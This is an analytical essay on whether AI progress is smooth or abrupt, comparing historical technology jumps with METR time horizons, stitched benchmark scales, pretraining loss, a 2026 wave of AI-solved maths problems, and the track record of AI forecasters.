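The research group AI Impacts wanted to know how often technology leaps ahead, and went through the history of 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace:

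jump = (new record − value the trend predicted) / earlier gain per year

Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when they are cold enough, are a clear case. The highest temperature at which any known material did this rose from 4.2 kelvins in 1911 to about 30 in 1986, or roughly a third of a kelvin a year. The next year's discovery worked above 90 kelvins, some 170 years ahead of a straight line through those two points. (Physicists had taken the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvins, so this supposed limit fared no better than the Exponential Time Hypothesis.)

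The number of years by which an advance beats the trend depends on which curve one extends. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and then in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its strength. The bomb was about 5,600 years ahead of the trend if earlier growth was exponential, or three million years ahead if it was linear. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, and Grace calculates that the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that.

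The result also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in technological progress* puts the first transatlantic telegraph cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Grace found ten clear jumps of more than a century of progress, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 53 smaller or less certain ones. These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers were looking for them. They are also a poor guide to the chance of a jump in any one year, since some of the trends cover thousands of years. If the average trend covered 200 years (an invented figure), ten large jumps in 37 trends would mean one per trend every 740 years. Someone who followed a hundred such trends would still see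 a large jump about every seven years, so a jump in any of them is much less surprising than a jump in a particular one.

This base rate applies only loosely to AI, because AI measures improve so fast. Ten years of progress at METR's original pace would multiply the time horizon by about 145,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). A ten-year jump would raise that to tasks that take one person about 350 working years. So even a dramatic break in an AI trend may equal only a few years of progress at the previous pace.

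### Time horizons

METR originally found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After an update in early 2026, the doubling time for recent models was about 3.5 months, though the figure varies slightly with the models included. In two years, the horizon would grow 2<sup>24/7</sup> ≈ 11 times at the slower pace and 2<sup>24/3.5</sup> ≈ 116 times at the faster one. At the faster pace, models would achieve in two years what would take four at the slower one.

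Before METR's November 2026 update, its plot had a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America, which would mean 64-fold growth in two years. In the update, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It also added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, since a test can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the difficulty in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

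Equal ratios of human time don't always represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passing through the easy range would have seemed to speed up without improving any faster. But Claude Opus 4.5 was well beyond that range, so this can't explain fast growth among the newest models.

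Errors in the human task times affect the estimated horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain and failed human attempts, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the faster pace it would shift the whole trend line by about four months without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

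Time horizons mostly cover software tasks that a computer can score, and a program can pass its tests and still be poor work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing code changes written by recent agents. The trend in useful work is as steep as the measured trend if that share stays constant, but flatter if the share rises as tasks get longer.

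### Stitching benchmarks together

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that a model with capability *C* gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α:

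score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the hinted scaling laws. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, and gentle if they range from easy to very hard.

Suppose every slope is 3. An old model scores 50% on an easy test and 5% on a medium one, which puts the medium test about one unit above the easy one. A newer model scores 50% on the medium test and 5% on a hard one, which puts the hard test about one unit above the medium one. If the newest model scores 50% on the hard test, it is about two units above the old model, although the two have never taken the same test.

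Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). They also found a formula that converts capability into a time horizon. By that formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by *e*<sup>3.69 × 0.55</sup> = 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. This agrees with METR's later trend, but some agreement was to be expected because they had fitted the conversion to METR's own data.

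On this scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. The gap of 0.74 units equals 16 months of average progress, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart. o3 therefore gained about five months on the trend, with roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. The true gain is probably larger, because including o3 makes the average trend steeper.

Models differ in ways that a single number doesn't capture. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on a geography test with images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

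### Tests for acceleration

A line on a graph can look bent by accident, so Epoch AI tested whether a bent line predicts better than a straight one. In April 2026 it took four measures: time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, the coding test WeirdML, and its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of the stitched scale. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The procedure had four steps:

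1. Fit every curve to the early data only, for instance the ECI up to June 2024.
2. Use it to predict the models that came out in the following months.
3. Add the next data point and repeat.
4. Compare the average errors of the curves, mainly at six months ahead.

On the three measures that had sped up, the best predictor was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models started higher than the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. Only the higher start is a jump in the strict sense, because the faster improvement is a change of pace that puts models further ahead of the older trend every year. Grace found the same combination in history. The first of Egypt's great pyramids was a jump in record height, and it began a century in which the record kept rising quickly.

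Other curves fit the data almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI can't say exactly how fast progress is now. WeirdML, the exception, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so they are weak evidence about progress elsewhere.

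An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) splits the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. These two doublings didn't add up to a fourfold speedup at the industry's leading edge, because Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and then replaced it as the leader.

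METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of that acceleration. Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic instead just got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because better AI could keep making research faster, while a company can catch up on a technique only once.

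The size of the change in pace is uncertain too. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) replotted Anthropic's scores and found that they fit fairly well to a single jump when the company moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, a doubled pace would add 30 points next year, while dprkay's line would add about 24. One more year of data might not show which is right, because a single model can easily score a few points above or below its trend.

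### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss has the sharpest break of the broad measures. It fell by about 0.117 in the nine months after February 2026, a rate of 0.156 a year. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same drop would have taken 5.3 years. Techkoll reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up from seven times to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. With that range, the progress made in those nine months would have taken between 3 and 7.5 years at the earlier rate.

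But as with the *Great Eastern*, a different earlier trend gives a different answer. If OpenAI's weak years in pretraining were the anomaly, one could take the average since GPT-3.5 instead. Loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.76 in some four years, or 0.058 a year, and at that pace the same nine months were worth two years. (This average includes the fast stretch, so it is a generous standard.)

The flat stretch may also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures might not correct for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new ones were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.955 instead of 0.91, a difference equal to two years of progress at the earlier pace. This could explain some of the flatness before 2026, but not the fall afterwards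 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, which adds a little evidence from a second company. Anthropic's loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR suggests that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

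According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning raised the ECI but hardly changed the loss. In 2026 the loss broke its trend and the ECI did not. Each measure has now had a break that the other lacks, so a forecaster who follows only one will miss the break in the other.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on some individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like worlds that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every world, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the best score had risen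 from 3% to 95.8% in about 18 months.

This jump can't be measured in years of progress, because a score near zero has no earlier pace to compare it with. In the stitching formula, the effect of progress on a score depends on the benchmark's slope. Eight months of average progress is 0.37 capability units, which would raise a score of 1% to 3% on a benchmark with a slope of 3, and to about 70% on one with a slope of 15. A slope of 15 would mean that nearly all the tasks were equally hard. A new benchmark's first score doesn't reveal its slope, so in March nobody could have told from the scores alone whether to expect 3% or 70% by November.

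The benchmark can still register further gains on the standard setup, but not on the adapted one.

### The wave in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tracks progress in mathematics by counting how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers have been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

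Most of the attention went to 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems were fully solved, another 27% were solved in special cases, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Mathematicians soon found errors that led to three withdrawals and 14 repairs.

One of the papers, with a proof in Lean, is about prime numbers. A formula predicts how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that its error is never much larger than *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. The error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. All the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and until October nobody could rule out zeros in more than a thin, narrowing sliver of it. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side, which limits the error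 to roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>, and this limit allows the prediction to be off by about 10<sup>21</sup>, or 5%. The Riemann hypothesis allows an error of only about 10<sup>12</sup>. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November.

Another paper settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The equation *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 2 has a solution in whole numbers (*x* = 3, *y* = 5) and others in fractions, such as *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383. The problem is whether any method can tell, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method can do this for whole-number solutions. The obvious way to extend the result to fractions was to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the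 fractions and then reuse the old proof, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need such a formula, and it shows that no method exists for fractions either.

Many mathematicians had not expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought the result on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Leech and colleagues say the zeta paper's main contribution was making two existing methods compatible. Both observations fit the idea that models can surpass their sources by combining what different people know.

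The results didn't take enormous effort either. According to Slashdot, OpenAI said almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The zeta result probably took much more. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole batch cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

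A count of solved problems doesn't measure how much each solution is worth. One paper in the batch reduces the time needed to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use widely, from *n* log *n* to *n* (log *n*)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup>. With a billion data points, and if nothing else changed, this would save about one step in three trillion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

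Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, also think understanding is missing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. Three days earlier, Tao (2026) had written that good open problems could become scarce. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most of them teach nothing. He compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean.

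A mathematician who solved a famous problem usually understood the solution and could explain it, so a record of solved problems was also a fair count of insights. An AI system can produce a solution before anyone understands it. The jump in solved problems may therefore be much larger than the jump in mathematical knowledge.

### How a threshold produces both

The records differ greatly when one states them in the same unit:

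| Record | Time taken | Earlier pace | Years of progress at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2 years | Doubling every 7 months | 4 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 9 months | 0.022 a year | 5.3 |
| Top 100 open problems | 6 months | 4 a year (the record) | 8 |
| Top 100 open problems | 6 months | Under 1 a year (the average) | Over 34 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8 months | Unknown | Unknown |

The history of flight shows how progress can be smooth on broad measures and still abrupt in a single field. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. They got faster gradually, and so did aeroplanes, which had managed about 30 miles an hour in 1903. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean, so their progress didn't affect the record. When their range became long enough, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record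 jumped without requiring a jump in the speed or range of aeroplanes.

The same thing can happen to an AI model. Suppose that capability on the stitched scale rises by exactly 0.5 a year. A field has 100 open problems of about equal difficulty, with *D* = 3 and a slope of 8. The time horizons below come from the conversion by Ho and colleagues:

| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Problems within reach |
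|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 16 minutes | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 11 hours | 50 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 69 hours | 98 |

The time horizon grows about sixfold every year, with no break in the trend. The field goes from solving almost none of its problems to solving half of them in one year, and nearly all of them the next year.

This is especially likely with open problems, because people have already solved the easier ones. While a steadily improving model is still below the level of mathematicians, it can solve more and more problems, but none that are still open. Once it passes that level, it has decades of unsolved problems to work through at once. Human ability therefore does show up in the record of progress in mathematics, as the point where the count of solved open problems starts rising quickly. The pace in the first months after that point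 is also misleadingly high, because AI systems are working through a backlog. If they kept resolving 32 of these problems every six months, they would finish djbinder's list in about 13 months.

Averaging can also keep a broad index smooth even when one field jumps, so a steady index is no evidence that every field in it is steady. If one of 38 equally weighted benchmarks goes from 1% to 70% and the others don't change, the average rises by less than two points. In the same way, the loss curve can stay smooth while a model learns single skills abruptly.

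Changes in people's priorities can also produce jumps. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, while the previous record that Grace knows of was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but not worth building until someone wanted to frighten Parisians. Likewise, AI companies chose to have their models attempt thousands of open problems in 2026. Had they done so a year earlier, the models would presumably have solved a few, and the wave of solutions would have looked less sudden.

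So the smooth and abrupt measures are compatible, probably in large part because of a threshold. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's pretraining loss also departed from its trend in the same year, and a loss has no threshold to cross. The available records can't show how much of the wave in mathematics came from faster progress and how much came from steady progress reaching a threshold.

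Some thresholds are known in advance. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its path must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, which was far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace notes that someone following rocket progress could have predicted that the speed record would leap as soon as rockets had the range. The width of the ocean was known, but nobody knew how hard the Riemann hypothesis was for a machine, so even a perfect forecast of the models' general capability would not have given the date of the proof.

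## How well forecasters have done

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer as about 2054, a wait of about 30 years. OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem on fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was solved that November.

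One hugely wrong forecast doesn't show how well forecasters usually do, because those are the forecasts people retell. Forecasting contests are better evidence because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. MATH consists of competition maths problems, and MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool the system.

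*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on MATH, then 6.9%, to rise to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but resistance to altered images improved more slowly.

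The forecasters had some bad luck. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day of the deadline, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for another forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record whose forecasters didn't have that limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that MATH scores would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

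Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were fairly accurate. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) places the actual MATH score, 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. He had listed ways models might improve, such as greater size and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Metaculus's crowd did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. The second round suggests that forecasters can correct a bias once they have seen it, though two questions are a small sample and Steinhardt had just seen Minerva's results prove everyone's forecasts wrong.

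### A tournament that also covered the climate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

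| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasts were poor, but the four errors are not independent. Better language models raise all of these scores together, so anyone who underestimated the models in general would have gotten all four wrong.

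The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that they were not simply too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

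On both AI and climate, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore come less from their knowledge than from a general tendency among experts to expect a lot from their own field.

### Surveys of researchers

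AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents. Their median date for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

Nobody can check the accuracy of these dates yet, but a shift of 13 years in one year suggests that the previous date was too late. A good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions about equally often, because someone who knows that next year's news will bring their forecast forward should bring it forward now. However, a single shift could also reflect one year of unusual news.

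The answers also conflict. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after their date for machines being able to do every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes the gap to the time businesses need to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and an occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. People who picture tasks seem to give different answers from people who picture whole jobs. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) adds that a survey's headline date depends on how analysts fit a curve to each answer and combine the curves.

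### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It has 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The vast majority of their forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

In August and September 2025 the panel considered whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of the doubters pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, 0.04 a year, the chance of at least one more solution would be

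1 − *e*<sup>−0.04*t*</sup>

after *t* years, or 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's first two figures are thus about what one would get by assuming that mathematics carried on at its human pace and that AI helped with whatever got solved. This may be a coincidence, but it fits the arguments that the doubters gave.

Some doubters had a better reason, which was that the prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award. A strict reading of the question therefore rules out 2027, however good the proof is. They may still turn out to be right about the question despite misjudging the mathematics.

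The panel's forecasts for time horizons went wrong in a different way, by implying slower growth than the recent pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and that the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent pace, would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

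Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, expected faster progress than most of its members. In 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date, but AI systems had reached 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic output by now were right.

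Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made forecasts for the year in mid-January, and by early March the one about time horizons already seemed clearly too conservative.

### When forecasters were nearly right

A survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, had better results. Its 421 respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year ahead. They weren't very representative of any group. Most had some but not much experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a higher figure means the gain was larger than they forecast.

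| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
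| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with some too high and others too low. Some respondents had seen a new result from OpenAI's o3 before they answered, which had already raised the programming score to 71.7%. Measured from that score, programming made only 56% of the expected gain. The revenue figure makes the forecasters look slightly worse than they were, because the starting value was partly out of date. Epoch AI thinks the outdated value explains only some of the miss.

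People who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 did no better or worse on these questions than people who expected it later. There was also no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction in the 2022 tournament. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2040 or 2050 to believe.

### Forecasts that were too fast

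The best-documented forecast that proved too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with numerical predictions that others could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At those rates, an event that the scenario placed twelve months ahead would take 16 to 18 months.

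The worst miss in *AI 2027* was in programming. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Its authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Revenue, however, exceeded the forecast. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion. Although *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, it was closer to the truth than most of the expert forecasts above.

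Other forecasts were much further off. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020. Karnofsky (2025) wrote in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that driverless taxis had only recently become a reality. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four more failed forecasts: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

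Most of these forecasts were about how AI would be used in the world, which depends on more than what it can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares driverless cars to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with each new set of regulations. Politics is also hard to forecast. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judges that its technical parts held up but its political and cultural parts mostly didn't.

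Nearly all forecasters underestimated AI revenue, which is a measure of use, so they don't always expect abilities too late and their use too early. They may have underestimated revenue because customers can pay for a chatbot without a regulator's approval.

### What a list of famous misses leaves out

A list of failed forecasts can suggest that people overestimate AI or that they underestimate it, depending on which forecasts are included. AI Forecast Ledger grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI", and only one of the five settled so far came true. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, and a company's chief executive has good reason to promise a lot. Karnofsky's examples mostly show people underestimating AI. An economist bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably get an A on his exams before 2029, and conceded three months later. An entrepreneur offered $10,000 to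 anyone who could get a language model to do a certain task, and paid up after two days. These stories are true, but tasks that AI couldn't do in 2023 and still can't do rarely get written about.

Benchmarks have a similar bias. Karnofsky notes that researchers prefer tests that are neither trivial nor impossibly hard for current systems, so the tests we hear about are the ones where progress was already likely.

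Timing can also bias the results, even in fair contests. Suppose that in 2025 a panel forecasts that ten abilities will arrive in 2030, but five arrive in 2026 and five in 2034. At the end of 2026, a scorecard would show five forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast, because no ability can be late until 2030 has passed. Todd's finding that AI reached his 2030 level on FrontierMath more than three years early is subject to this bias, since it was made before 2030.

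One-year forecasts avoid the problem because they can all be checked at the same time. In the AI Digest's survey, two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two predicted too little progress and one predicted too much. So forecasters have probably tended to underestimate AI's abilities in recent years, but by less than the best-known examples suggest. The large errors mostly involve abilities that AI systems barely had when people made the forecasts, such as solving problems from the MATH benchmark in 2021 and open problems in 2025.

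State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades an annual report's forecasts for the following twelve months. It shows that dates are hard to predict even when the direction is right. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. A year later this counted as a miss, but it came true soon afterwards.

### Trends, brains and experts

Besides asking experts, there are broadly two ways to forecast what AI will be able to do. One, which Erdil (2025) calls extrapolation in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, is to look at what AI can do and how fast that is changing, then extend the trend. The other is to work out how hard a task is from first principles, using the resources of the human brain and the supply of training data.

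Extrapolation has a good record wherever there is a trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Even the median of all the participants didn't beat the trend. (Many questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such rules.)

But a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how quickly a low score rises under a steady trend. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used to join benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees a low score rise by two points and adds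 two more points a year will therefore predict far too slow a rise.

When AI can't do a task at all, forecasters have no trend to extend. Erdil shows how people instead assume that future AI will be like present AI, only better. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne thought that computers could take over only what a programmer could spell out in rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

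Erdil's own method starts from the human brain, which does perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is enough to train an adult. AI companies already use more than that, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found by a search equivalent to at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations. Erdil assumes that people have used 10<sup>30</sup> operations so far and will have used 10<sup>33</sup> by 2030, and that the search is equally likely to succeed at each power of ten up to 10<sup>45</sup>. Researchers would then cover 3 of the remaining 15 powers by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and considers the resulting 10% a low estimate, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

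The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If evolution's search had used at most 10<sup>38</sup> operations, the same calculation would give 3 in 8, or 38%, before the halving. So the method predicts dates poorly, and Erdil himself has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

It did better on the order in which abilities would arrive. Erdil argued in March 2025 that people have evolved very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for science, so AI should acquire scientific reasoning comparatively early. At the time, economists commonly treated scientific skill as protection against automation. The wave of mathematical results in 2026 fits his argument, but it also fits the simpler one that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers.

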